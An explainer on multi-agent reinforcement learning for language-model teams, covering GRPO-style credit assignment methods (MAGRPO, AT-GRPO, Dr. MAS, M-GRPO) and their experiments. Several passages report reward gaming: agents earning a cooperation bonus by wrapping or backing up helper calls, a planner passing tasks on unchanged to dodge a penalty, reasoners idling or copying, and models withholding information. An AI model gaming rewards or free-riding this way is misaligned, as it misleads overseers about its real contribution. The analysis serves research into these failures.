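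Experiments by Peshkin and colleagues also showed that a shared reward can teach cooperation. Two agents learned a simplified game of football on a 6-by-5 grid, each seeing only who had the ball and what was in the four neighbouring cells. When the researchers removed the option of passing, the team did significantly worse against a greedy opponent and a defensive one, so the agents had learned to make use of each other. Against an opponent that moved at random, passing made no difference.

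### Four rollouts of the two-part program

A single group can look much less fair than the average. For example, the date-sorting team might make four attempts and get both halves right only in the first.

| Rollout | A's half | B's half | Reward | MAGRPO advantage | With GRPO's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
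| 3 | wrong | right | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | right | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Model A wrote a correct function three times and received a negative advantage for two of them. With GRPO's scaling, the advantage for A's correct attempts still averages $(1.73-0.58-0.58)/3=+0.19$, against −0.58 for its incorrect attempt. B's correct attempts average +0.58 and its incorrect ones −0.58. Under MAGRPO, which only subtracts the mean, the averages are +0.08 and −0.25 for A, and +0.25 and −0.25 for B. Both methods therefore push both models towards correct code on balance.

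The undeserved penalties average out only for methods that recur, as with sound steps in a single model's answers. If A's three correct functions each read the dates differently, training on this group makes the first more likely and the other two less likely, although all three work.

In this example a wrong half can never receive a positive advantage, because the program succeeds only if both halves are right. With partial credit, a wrong part can receive one. Suppose three agents each produce one part, and the reward is the number of parts that are right. A rollout in which only A is right scores 1, and one in which only A is wrong scores 2. If those two rollouts form a group, A's wrong part gets an advantage of +0.5 and its right part gets −0.5.

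### How noise grows with the team

Such reversals become more common as teams grow. Suppose the team reward is a sum of separate contributions, $R=c_1+\dots+c_n$, where $c_k$ depends only on agent $k$'s output and the agents sample independently. Write $s_i$ for $\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(y_i\mid x_i)$ and let the baseline be the true average reward. One rollout's contribution to agent $i$'s update is then

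$$(R-\mathbb{E}R)\,s_i=(c_i-\mathbb{E}c_i)\,s_i+\sum_{k\neq i}(c_k-\mathbb{E}c_k)\,s_i$$

The first term on the right contains everything agent $i$ can learn about its own output, and it doesn't depend on the size of the team. The sum contains its teammates' luck. It is zero on average, but if every contribution has variance $v$, it adds

$$(n-1)\,v\,\mathbb{E}\|s_i\|^2$$

to the variance of the update. Averaging over $N$ independent rollouts divides this by $N$. To hold the noise from teammates at a fixed level, the number of rollouts must therefore grow in proportion to $n-1$.

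If each agent contributes 1 or 0 with equal probability, $v$ is 0.25. An agent that contributes 1 instead of 0 raises the team reward by 1, while random variation in its teammates' contributions typically moves the reward by 0.5 with one teammate, 1.5 with nine and 5 with a hundred. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

Real rewards are rarely a plain sum. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, derived a limit on the noise that doesn't need that assumption. They compared two estimates of agent $i$'s gradient, one using the value of the whole team's joint action and the other using $q_i$, which already averages over the teammates. Both are right on average. For a single turn, the extra variance of the first is at most

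$$B_i^2\sum_{k\neq i}\varepsilon_k^2\;\le\;(n-1)\,(\varepsilon B_i)^2$$

where $B_i$ is the largest possible length of $s_i$. The number $\varepsilon_k$ is the most that agent $k$'s choice can move the expected reward away from its average over agent $k$'s choices, with everyone else's actions fixed, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest of these numbers. With several turns, the limit also includes a factor for how heavily later rewards count.

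The additive form comes from revealing the agents' actions one at a time. In the evenly matched pair, the expected reward starts at 0.25. Learning whether A's half is right moves it to 0.5 or 0, a change with variance 0.0625. If A was right, learning about B then moves it from 0.5 to 1 or 0. If A was wrong, B makes no difference. This second change has an average variance of 0.125. The two variances add up to 0.1875, the variance of the team reward, even though the reward is not a sum of contributions. Kuba and colleagues prove that any joint reward can be decomposed this way.

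Their result is an upper limit, so the noise need not grow in proportion to team size. A teammate whose output hardly affects the reward adds little noise. Kuba and colleagues show that a baseline that accounts for the teammates' actions removes the growth with team size without adding bias, so the problem is not inherent in having teammates.

The learning signal also shrinks when success requires every part to be right. If ten agents each get their part right half the time, the team succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. More than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so no agent learns anything from those groups.

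When agents share one reward, even a better optimiser can't entirely avoid needing more trials as the team grows. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) considers teams in which every agent has one right and one wrong action and the learner observes only the fraction of agents that chose correctly. With $n$ agents, each trial returns one of $n+1$ values, so $m$ trials can distinguish at most $(n+1)^m$ cases, but there are $2^n$ possible sets of right actions. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the team reward therefore needs a number of trials proportional to $n$, up to a logarithmic factor. If each agent has its own reward, the number grows only with the logarithm of $n$, under some assumptions about exploration and how many neighbours each agent affects.

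This limit does not constrain small teams. The formula gives a minimum of less than one trial for ten agents and about seven for a hundred. But policy gradient methods need far more trials than the minimum. In a simulation with hundreds of agents, Bagnell and Ng found that a gradient method using the team reward did significantly worse than a method that used the same reward to estimate each agent's contribution by least squares.

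Agents learn faster from separate rewards but can end up badly coordinated, as in the game with the carelessly split reward. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) describes the same trade-off.

### An agent whose output is ignored

The noise is easiest to see when an agent has no influence on the reward. Suppose B includes its own date reader and never calls A's function. The team reward then depends only on B, so every output from A has the same $q_A$. A's expected update is zero because its advantage is unrelated to what it wrote and $s_A$ averages to zero.

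Any actual group still moves A. If B succeeds in one rollout out of four, A's output in that rollout gets +1.73 and its other three get −0.58, just as if A had made the difference. The size of the resulting push follows from two facts: the squares of GRPO's scaled advantages always average 1 in a group with unequal rewards, and A's gradients are independent of those advantages. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the mean squared length of the update is

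$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}A_j\,s_{A,j}\Big\|^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}\|s_A\|^2}{G}$$

With four rollouts, A's typical update is half as long as the gradient of a single output, and with 64 it is an eighth as long. MAGRPO's updates are 0.43 times as long as these, where 0.43 is the group's standard deviation in this example.

These pushes point in random directions, so over $T$ updates they move A a distance that grows roughly with $\sqrt T$, rather than with $T$ as consistent pushes would. The drift is slow compared with real learning, but it continues for as long as B's results vary. If the agents share weights, it disturbs B immediately. Otherwise it does no harm while B doesn't use A's output, but it can matter later if B starts to call a function that A no longer writes well. A drift penalty would pull A back towards its starting point, but MAGRPO normally doesn't include one.

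### Writing experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested MAGRPO on pairs of Qwen3-1.7B models, which are small open models from Alibaba. In one task, the agents summarised a Reddit post, one in a short paragraph and the other in more detail. In the second task, they expanded a scientific abstract into an introduction, with one agent covering the background and the other the methods. The agents wrote in parallel and trained for 1,500 steps. Liu and colleagues compared them with a single untrained Qwen3-4B model and three untrained pairs of Qwen3-1.7B models.

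| System | Summaries: total score | Introductions: total score |
|---|---|---|
| Single 4B model | 36.7% | 44.9% |
| Untrained pair, in parallel | 23.2% | 59.6% |
| Untrained pair, one after the other | 21.7% | 87.7% |
| Untrained pair, one round of discussion | 22.3% | 76.6% |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO | 94.5% | 93.1% |

The trained pair was also about three times as fast as the single model, taking 2.1 seconds for the summaries instead of 6.6. Most of the speedup came from writing in parallel, since the untrained parallel pair took 2.1 seconds too.

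The large gains in score are weaker evidence of better writing than they seem. Fixed rules calculated the score from the two texts' relative length and vocabulary, the overlap between their words, and the variety of transition words, such as those marking contrast or explanation. Nothing checked whether a summary was accurate. For the summaries, the score for structure rose from 25.9% in the untrained parallel pair to 98.7%, while the score for consistent style fell slightly. A detailed summary earned full marks for length if it was 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the short one, but the prompts didn't mention this range. The trained agents could learn it from the reward, while the untrained comparison systems could meet it only by chance.

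This is still evidence that a shared advantage can coordinate two agents. The relative length of their texts depends on both agents, and they learned to control it without reading each other's work.

### Coding experiments and the cooperation bonus

In the coding experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the helper-and-main-function pair, two Qwen2.5-Coder-3B models, and compared it with the single 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. They also trained the single model with GRPO, which makes the comparison fairer. They used both HumanEval and CoopHumanEval, a set they built from HumanEval problems that divide naturally into parts, along with some new ones. They averaged the results over ten runs.

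| System | HumanEval: tests passed | HumanEval: total return | CoopHumanEval: tests passed | CoopHumanEval: total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 7B model | 64.8% | – | 63.4% | – |
| Single 7B model, trained | 65.6% | – | 66.7% | – |
| Untrained pair, in parallel | 42.5% | 53.9% | 40.1% | 54.3% |
| Untrained pair, one after the other | 56.4% | 63.1% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% | 86.0% |
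| MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 88.5% |

On HumanEval, single-turn training raised the pair's total return to 83.7%, yet the pair passed fewer tests than the untrained single model, because the return also includes a bonus for cooperation. The scorer checks in order whether both functions are present, whether the joined program is valid Python, how many tests it passes, and whether the main function uses the helper. Calling the helper earns a basic bonus, and the main function earns more if it does something substantial besides passing along the helper's result. A single model has no comparable return because it has no helper to call.

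The bonus accounts for much of the gain. The parallel pair's cooperation score on HumanEval rose from 22.7% before training to 83.4% after, while its share of tests passed rose from 42.5% to 61.6%. A program needs to pass only one test to earn the bonus. If only fully correct programs could earn it, the cooperation score could not be higher than the share of tests passed, as it is after training.

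HumanEval also contains problems that are too small to divide, such as finding the length of a string. These problems don't need a helper, but calling one still earns a higher reward. Liu and colleagues report that this led to main functions that only wrapped the helper, and made training unstable. CoopHumanEval leaves these problems out. On that benchmark, the trained pair passed 71.2% of tests, compared with 63.4% for the untrained single model and 66.7% for the trained single model.

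The lead over the trained single model is small, and the test set was probably small too. Most of the published rates for passing every test in at least one of several attempts are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests about 16 problems, so one problem would be worth more than six percentage points. The lead disappears with ten attempts per problem. The single-turn pair fully solved 81.2% of CoopHumanEval problems at least once, and the untrained single model solved 81.3%. On HumanEval, the pair solved 71.0% and the untrained model solved 83.9%.

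The multi-turn version did better, but after the first turn its agents revised their functions using error reports from tools or edits suggested by an external model. The single models in the table received no such feedback.

None of these experiments compared the shared advantage with another way of assigning credit. They also used teams of two, where only one teammate adds noise to each agent's advantage, so they give little indication of how well MAGRPO would work with ten or a hundred agents.

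Judging from the programs, the pair seems to have earned its bonus in two ways. In some programs, the agents divided the work properly. To swap upper and lower case in a string, for example, the helper converts one character and the main function loops over the string. More often, the main agent called the helper but also wrote its own full solution as a backup. In a problem that asks for the larger of two values, it put the helper call inside a block that catches errors, so the backup would run if the helper crashed. This makes small models' code more reliable, and the call still counts as cooperation. But it also weakens the helper's learning signal, because when the backup works, the tests give the same result as if the helper's code had worked.

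## When the outputs in a group are not comparable

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. This still holds when a team writes in parallel for one turn, as the MAGRPO coding pair does, because all of an agent's outputs respond to the same prompt.

In other team layouts, the outputs in a group are not comparable. A coder and a tester have different instructions, so a group that pools their outputs compares programs with unit tests. In a sequential team, an agent's prompt includes what its teammates wrote earlier, which differs between rollouts. A lead agent may also call a search agent in only some rollouts. The search agent then has no outputs for the rest of the group, and the rollouts that do include it are often those where the team was struggling.

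Suppose model B reads A's date function before writing its own half. If A's function crashes, the program fails whatever B writes, and B's output gets a negative advantage because of the prompt it received. Zhao and colleagues argue that such differences between prompts bias the advantage. They do for B in that rollout, where its expected reward is 0 while the group's average may be 0.25. But the rewards of the other rollouts don't depend on what B writes in this one, so their mean is still a valid baseline. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, B's update is noisier but still right on average.

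In the evenly matched pair, a third of the variance in the team reward comes from whether A's half is right. If all of B's outputs in a group followed the same function from A, that third would not affect the comparison between them.

### Sampling alternatives from one context

*Stronger Together* (Zhao and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents a training method that builds groups of this kind, called agent- and turn-wise GRPO (AT-GRPO). It puts two outputs in the same group only if the same agent wrote them at the same turn of the same attempt.

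Complete rollouts can't fill such groups. Four attempts at a problem start from one prompt, but their histories differ after the first outputs, so each later output would be alone in its group. AT-GRPO therefore branches at every step:

1. The agent whose turn it is writes four candidates in response to the same prompt.
2. The training program scores them and computes their advantages relative to one another.
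3. The highest-scoring candidate becomes part of the conversation. The other three go no further, but all four contribute to training.
4. The next agent reads the updated conversation and writes four candidates of its own.

Two agents working for four turns produce 32 outputs this way. Continuing every candidate instead would lead to $4^8$, or 65,536, separate conversations.

The four candidates share a history, so nothing an earlier teammate did can explain a difference between their scores. Counterfactual baselines already hold those earlier outputs fixed. According to Zhang, two alternatives must start from the same state, including hidden parts such as files that a tool has changed, and what follows them must obey the same rules. The average difference in final reward is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one over the other.

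AT-GRPO gives candidates a common starting point but scores each one before the next agent acts, so the score can include only what is measurable at that moment. Each agent's team reward and its local reward, the score for its own work, count equally. For the coder, the team reward is the share of reference tests that its program passes. Its local reward gives 80% of the weight to that same share and 10% each to whether the program compiles and whether it runs without errors.

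Writing a different unit test does not change the current program, so the tester's four candidates all get the same team reward, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The tester's advantages then depend only on its local reward for correct tests, not on whether a test later helped the coder find a bug.

Zhao and colleagues justify continuing from the best candidate by assuming that a candidate with a higher immediate score is never less likely to lead to eventual success. This is plausible for a program that passes more tests than another, but less plausible for the tests themselves, since a trivial test can be as correct as one that exposes a mistake.

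Picking the best candidate also changes the next agent's training inputs. If a coder is right half the time, at least one of its four candidates is right 94% of the time. The next agent therefore receives far fewer incorrect programs during training than it will when the coder writes only one program.

### Results with AT-GRPO

The table gives accuracy in percent for teams of 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems. AIME is a mathematics competition whose two 2024 papers have 30 questions in total.

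| Task | Untrained team | Team with GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared weights | AT-GRPO, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Route-finding | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| CodeContests | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Ordinary GRPO made the teams worse on all four code and mathematics benchmarks in the table. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the mismatched histories. But histories also diverge in route-finding, where GRPO did as well as AT-GRPO, so the mismatch does not always ruin training. AT-GRPO greatly improved performance on Sokoban but beat the untrained team by half a point or less on CodeContests and OlympiadBench.

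The comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from the grouping, because AT-GRPO also samples new candidates at every step and continues the best one, and Zhao and colleagues did not test these changes separately. They also tested whether the method needs detailed rewards. The standard rewards in the games include hints, such as whether a move lies on a shortest path. When the rewards covered only final success and a format check, accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on route-finding, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku. It is unclear how the three discarded candidates get a final result in this version, since the published algorithm continues only one.

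AT-GRPO also made better use of larger teams. With seven agents, it scored 47.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.1% for ordinary GRPO. The extra sampling makes training slower. Each training iteration took about ten minutes for a two-agent coding team, twice as long as for a single agent.

### A separate mean and standard deviation for each agent

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smaller change that works with complete rollouts. Each output still receives the reward of its whole rollout, but the program normalises that reward with the mean and standard deviation for the agent that wrote the output. If an agent acts three times in one rollout, that rollout's reward counts three times in the agent's statistics.

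Their argument concerns the size of the updates. Write $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the whole group's rewards, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for those of the rewards attached to agent $i$'s outputs. With ordinary GRPO, one output contributes $g_i=\frac{R-\bar R}{\sigma}\,s_i$ to the update, where $s_i$ is the direction that makes the output more likely. Feng and colleagues prove that

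$$\mathbb{E}\|g_i\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|s_i\|^2\;\frac{\sigma_i^2+(\mu_i-\bar R)^2}{\sigma^2}+\Delta_i$$

The fraction comes from splitting $R-\bar R$ into $(R-\mu_i)+(\mu_i-\bar R)$ and averaging its square over the agent's outputs. The cross term vanishes because $R-\mu_i$ averages to zero. The correction $\Delta_i$ is the covariance between the squared length of $s_i$ and the squared advantage. Feng and colleagues report that this correction is usually much smaller than the main term. When rewards are normalised with the agent's own statistics, the fraction is exactly 1.

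Suppose nine of ten rollouts succeed, and a search agent acts once in each of two rollouts, one of which is the failure. The group has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09. The search agent's rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the factor is

$$\frac{0.25+(0.5-0.9)^2}{0.09}=\frac{0.41}{0.09}\approx4.6$$

The search agent's advantages are +0.33 for the success and −3 for the failure, instead of the +1 and −1 that its own statistics would give. Its typical gradient is therefore about 2.1 times as long. The failure dominates the update because failures are rare in the group, although they make up half of this agent's outputs.

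The factor can also be small. For example, it is 0.11 if the search agent acts in only two rollouts and both succeed. Using the agent's own statistics would then give it no learning signal, because its rewards are all equal.

Feng and colleagues show that the gradient grows without limit if the factor does. With a fixed group size, however, the factor is bounded, because it is an average of squared advantages. In a group of $G$ rollouts, no squared advantage can exceed $G-1$, which is reached when all rollouts but one get the same reward. For groups of five, the factor is therefore at most 4, which at most doubles the typical gradient's length. In one of their runs with groups of five, the search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 and then became undefined. A mismatch between the group's statistics and the agent's may have started this, but something else must have amplified it over successive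 updates.

### Experiments on mathematics and search

Feng and colleagues tested two kinds of team. In the mathematics team, a solver proposes an answer and a verifier accepts it or asks for another attempt, for at most two rounds. In the search team, a verifier decides whether the team has enough information, then calls either a search agent or an agent that writes the answer. Each group contained eight rollouts for mathematics and five for search. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six mathematics benchmarks or seven question-answering benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each question.

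| Models | Weights | One agent with GRPO | Team with GRPO | Team with Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, 4B | separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8B | shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, 8B | separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3B | shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, 3B | separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7B | shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
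| Search, 7B | separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS beat ordinary GRPO in every row. Feng and colleagues summarise the results as relative gains of 5.6% for mathematics and 15.2% for search, which equal 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the gain in search comes from the last row, where the team trained with GRPO learned never to call its search agent. The average gain across the other three search rows is 1.8 points.

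The mathematics results are harder to explain with the lemma. Both agents act once or twice in every rollout, so their statistics cannot differ much from the group's. With groups of eight, the factor cannot exceed about 1.7. Gains of 2.2 to 4.5 points seem large for such a small correction. Chance may account for some of them, since there is only one published result per configuration.

Feng and colleagues also changed the mean and the standard deviation separately in the 7-billion-parameter search team with separate weights. The last column shows how much of the factor of 4.6 in the ten-rollout example would remain under each setting.

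| Mean | Standard deviation | Accuracy | Factor in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| group's | group's | 28.0% | 4.6 |
| agent's | group's | 39.1% | 2.8 |
| group's | agent's | 42.9% | 1.6 |
| agent's | agent's | 43.8% | 1.0 |

Using the agent's own standard deviation helped more than using its own mean. Feng and colleagues say this is probably because the agents' rewards differ more in spread than in average level. The example has the same order, but other numbers could reverse the middle two rows. All four runs used the configuration in which GRPO had collapsed, so they show that either change prevents most of the damage, but not how much each would help a team that was already learning well.

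*MARSHAL* (2025), which trains language models by having them play games in different roles, provides further evidence that the benefit of separate normalisation depends on how much the agents' rewards differ. Removing separate normalisation for each role hurt performance in noughts and crosses and in a simple form of poker, where the players' returns differ. It had only a mild effect in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where their returns are similar.

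Feng and colleagues also compare their 8-billion-parameter mathematics teams with the published AT-GRPO results. On AIME 2024, Dr. MAS scores higher with shared weights (54.8% against 50.0%) but much lower with separate weights (44.6% against 57.0%). These figures don't show which method of normalising is better, because the teams had different workflows and training data, and Feng and colleagues averaged 16 sampled attempts while Zhao and colleagues scored a single deterministic one.

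### When separate statistics make no difference

If each agent acts exactly once in every rollout, its rewards are the group's rewards. Then $\mu_i=\bar R$ and $\sigma_i=\sigma$, and Dr. MAS computes the same advantages as GRPO. The same is true if an agent always acts three times. Dr. MAS therefore doesn't help the two models writing the date-sorting program, and A's correct functions in failed rollouts still get an advantage of −0.58.

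This also applies to some of the teams that Zeng and colleagues trained. They normalised rewards separately for each role, but their voting team always had three voters and one aggregator, so the advantages were the same as with a single mean and standard deviation for all roles. A voter with a wrong answer still received a positive advantage whenever the other agents led the team to a correct one.

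When the number of calls varies, separate statistics correct the scale of an agent's updates but do not show which agent helped. In the ten-rollout example, the search agent gets −1 for the failed rollout whether it found the wrong page or the answer agent misread the right one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that credit assignment across agents and turns remains unsolved.

### A lead agent with a varying number of calls

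*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-GRPO for a lead agent that delegates web research to a sub-agent with its own weights. The lead agent decides how often to call the sub-agent, so eight rollouts for one question contain eight lead-agent records but an unpredictable number of sub-agent records.

The lead agent's advantages come from ordinary GRPO over the eight rollouts. For the sub-agent, Hong and colleagues use eight calls from each rollout, because about 99% of rollouts make eight or fewer. If a rollout has fewer than eight, the program copies randomly chosen calls to make up the difference; if it has more, it drops the excess at random. The program then computes one mean and one standard deviation over all 64 calls. The rule does not cover a rollout with no calls, because there is nothing to copy.

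M-GRPO's copying gives every rollout equal weight, whereas Dr. MAS gives every call equal weight. Suppose one rollout succeeds after a single sub-agent call and another fails after seven, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Dr. MAS computes a mean of 1/8 for the sub-agent. M-GRPO first copies the single call seven times and one of the other seven calls once, so each rollout has eight calls and the mean is 1/2. This prevents a rollout with many calls from dominating, but it also counts the single call eight times, along with any accidental features of that call.

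Unequal numbers of calls also affect other parts of training. *Compositional RL* (2026) pools all the trained model's outputs for a question and averages the loss over their tokens, so a question whose rollouts call the model more often has more influence on the update. In Zeng and colleagues' teams with separate weights for each role, three parallel agents in the same role shared weights, which took three optimiser steps for every one that a single agent's weights took. The shared weights could drift after accuracy peaked, and merging the three steps into one delayed the decline in accuracy.

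M-GRPO also rewards the two agents differently. The lead agent's reward is 10% for correct formatting and 90% for a correct final answer. The sub-agent's reward is 10% for formatting, 40% for the lead agent's final answer, and 50% for a language model's judgement of how well the sub-agent carried out its subtask. An output in an invalid format gets zero. Correctly formatted sub-agent calls in the same rollout can differ only in the judge's score.

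Hong and colleagues call the balance between the last two parts crucial. Too much weight on the final answer would penalise a sub-agent for the lead agent's mistakes, while too much on the judge would reward work that scores well without helping the team. They give no results for other weights.

The 64 records still don't all come from the same prompt, because the lead agent writes a new instruction for each call. A sub-agent asked for a well-known date will tend to score higher than one asked for an obscure address, even if both search equally well. Dr. MAS has the same weakness. Both methods separate the agents, but only AT-GRPO compares responses to an identical prompt.

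Hong and colleagues trained two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and tested them on three benchmarks of web research and tool use. Training both agents gave better results than training only the lead agent, at checkpoints throughout the main stage of training. A single agent with all the tools earned the lowest training reward. The advantage of training both agents is evidence that the sub-agent benefits from training, but not that M-GRPO's separate statistics caused the improvement, since no run trained both agents with pooled statistics. In another comparison, the version that copies and drops calls learned better than an earlier implementation without this step. However, the earlier implementation also trained on outputs from outdated versions of the models, so the improvement may have come from fresher data.

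## When one agent does the work and another contributes little

A team can earn a high reward while one sub-agent contributes almost nothing yet gets the same credit as the rest. In the survey of orchestration traces, Zhang lists this among five recurring failures in multi-agent training. Economists call it free-riding, and reinforcement-learning researchers also use the term "lazy agents".

### What counts as free-riding

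The economic definition of free-riding depends on private costs. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give each agent the shared reward minus a cost for its own effort. They measure free-riding at an equilibrium as the difference between the two agents' expected costs. Suppose the team earns 1 if at least one agent works, and working costs 0.2. If only one agent works, it gets 0.8 and its idle partner gets 1. Neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the degree of free-riding is 0.2.

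GRPO teams usually have no such cost. An agent saves nothing by producing a blank output, so it would not count as free-riding under this definition, however little it did. Penalties can still introduce a cost. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a planning agent that could break a problem into parts, rewrite it, or pass it on unchanged, with a penalty for badly formatted output. A 1-billion-parameter planner soon passed everything on unchanged, which avoided the penalty, while an 8-billion-parameter planner learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem.

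For a team without private costs, a definition has to use contributions instead. An agent free-rides if replacing its outputs with blanks would hardly change the team's average reward, although the same model could raise that reward by behaving differently. Three comparisons, each with the teammates unchanged, separate this from cases that look similar:

| Case | Blank the agent's outputs | Let the same model do its best | Put a stronger model in the role |
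|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | little change | reward rises | reward rises |
| Useful specialisation | reward falls | little change | may rise |
| Rightly silent | little change | little change | little change |
| Merely weak | little change | little change | reward rises |

A checker that replies with one word can be indispensable if that word stops a wrong answer, so an agent's contribution should not be measured by how much it writes. The comparisons also need many tasks, because a checker that catches an error in one program out of twenty looks useless on the other nineteen.

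An agent may contribute little because it is too weak to do more, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. The 1-billion-parameter planner, for example, may have been unable to write a useful plan in the required format. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separated lack of ability from lack of cooperation by automating one side of the communication between agents. Several capable models withheld information even though helping was free and the instructions asked for it. The experiment involved no joint training, so some of the behaviour blamed on a team's shared reward may be present before training begins.

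### A planner and a reasoner

The best-known report of free-riding in a jointly trained language-model team concerns ReMA, a mathematics system by Wan and colleagues. A planner decides what to do next and a reasoner carries out the steps. In the multi-turn version, both roles share the same weights and differ only in their instructions. They alternate until the planner writes a finish marker, and then the reasoner gives the final answer. The reward is 1 only if that answer is correct and the planner has written the marker. GRPO then gives every turn the same advantage, regardless of which agent wrote it.

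Wan and colleagues saw accuracy on the training problems rise from about 55% to 70%, but under some limits on the number and length of turns, the system collapsed into long repetitions or into empty replies after a few turns.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a less obvious problem in teams that still produced answers. The trained reasoner often summarised the planner's message, copied it or left a blank. In one example, the team had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed that L occurs twice, overlooked the second E, and calculated 2,520. The reasoner replied with a blank, the planner ended the exchange, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoner could have helped by checking the count, but the planner had also done the reasoner's job.

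### Measuring influence by hiding a step

To find out how common this was, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each message affected the next one. A language model uses *attention* to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts a new one. The researchers blocked all attention to one message's tokens, in every layer, and compared the model's predictions for the following message with and without the block. They measured influence as the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.

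Suppose the next token is either "1260" or "2520", and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9 when it can use the reasoner's message. If blocking the message lowers this probability to 0.5, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)=0.37$. If blocking it lowers the probability only to 0.88, the divergence is 0.002, so the message made almost no difference.

Both agents had substantial influence in the untrained team, but after ReMA training the reasoner had much less than the planner. The same model had more influence as the reasoner before training, so a weak model alone is unlikely to explain the gap. During a longer run, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the planner's kept growing.

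Zhang and colleagues set these findings beside scores on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| System | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% | 375 |
| ReMA | 74.4% | 372 |
| ReMA, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% | 378 |
| Dr. MAMR, their own method | 78.4% | 392 |

The drop after ReMA training is 0.6 points, or three problems. With the prompt, the system solved six more problems than with ReMA, and the gap in influence narrowed but did not close. The prompt also told the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner, so the gain may not come from a more diligent reasoner. A single score near 75% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the first three rows are practically indistinguishable.

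The first two rows have a further problem. All seven benchmark scores that Zhang and colleagues list for the untrained model, and four of the seven for ReMA, match scores in Wan and colleagues' paper to two decimal places. In that paper, 75.0 is the score of one model working alone, and 74.4 is the score of a version of ReMA with a single turn and separate weights. If Zhang and colleagues took the numbers from that paper, the comparison does not show how joint training affected the team whose influence they measured.

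In a separate experiment, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) found no drop. Their paper, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, reports training a similar pair on ReMA's shared reward with the same 7-billion-parameter model. The pair's MATH500 score rose from 74.4% to 75.4%. With three other models, the gains were between 5.6 and 31.6 points. These are single runs, but they make it unlikely that a shared reward generally lowers accuracy on this test. The score could still rise with an idle reasoner if the planner improved enough.

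### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the reasoner's behaviour to a detail of ReMA's objective. For each rollout, the training program averages the turns' contributions, which means dividing by the number of turns. Let $Z_t(\tau)$ be the contribution of turn $t$ in rollout $\tau$ before this division, and $T(\tau)$ the number of turns. The contribution to the update is then

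$$g_t(\tau)=\frac{Z_t(\tau)}{T(\tau)}$$

Their theorem compares two continuations of the same exchange that earn the same final reward, a short one with $T_S$ turns and a long one with $T_L$. It states that

$$\text{if}\quad\kappa=\frac{\|Z_t(\text{long})\|}{\|Z_t(\text{short})\|}<\frac{T_L}{T_S},\quad\text{then}\quad\|g_t(\text{short})\|>\|g_t(\text{long})\|$$

Dividing the short exchange's contribution by the long one's gives $(T_L/T_S)/\kappa$, which proves the result. Suppose one exchange takes two turns and the other six, both reach the right answer, and both have an advantage of +1. If both undivided contributions have length 1, then $\kappa=1$, which is below the threshold of 3. The short exchange contributes 1/2 at that turn and the long one 1/6. The long exchange's undivided contribution would have to be three times as large for the two to be equal.

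When both answers are wrong, the same numbers become −1/2 and −1/6. Zhang and colleagues write that the short exchange is then penalised less, but their formula penalises it three times as much as the long one. Like GRPO's division by answer length, the division therefore favours short exchanges when the answers are right and long ones when they are wrong.

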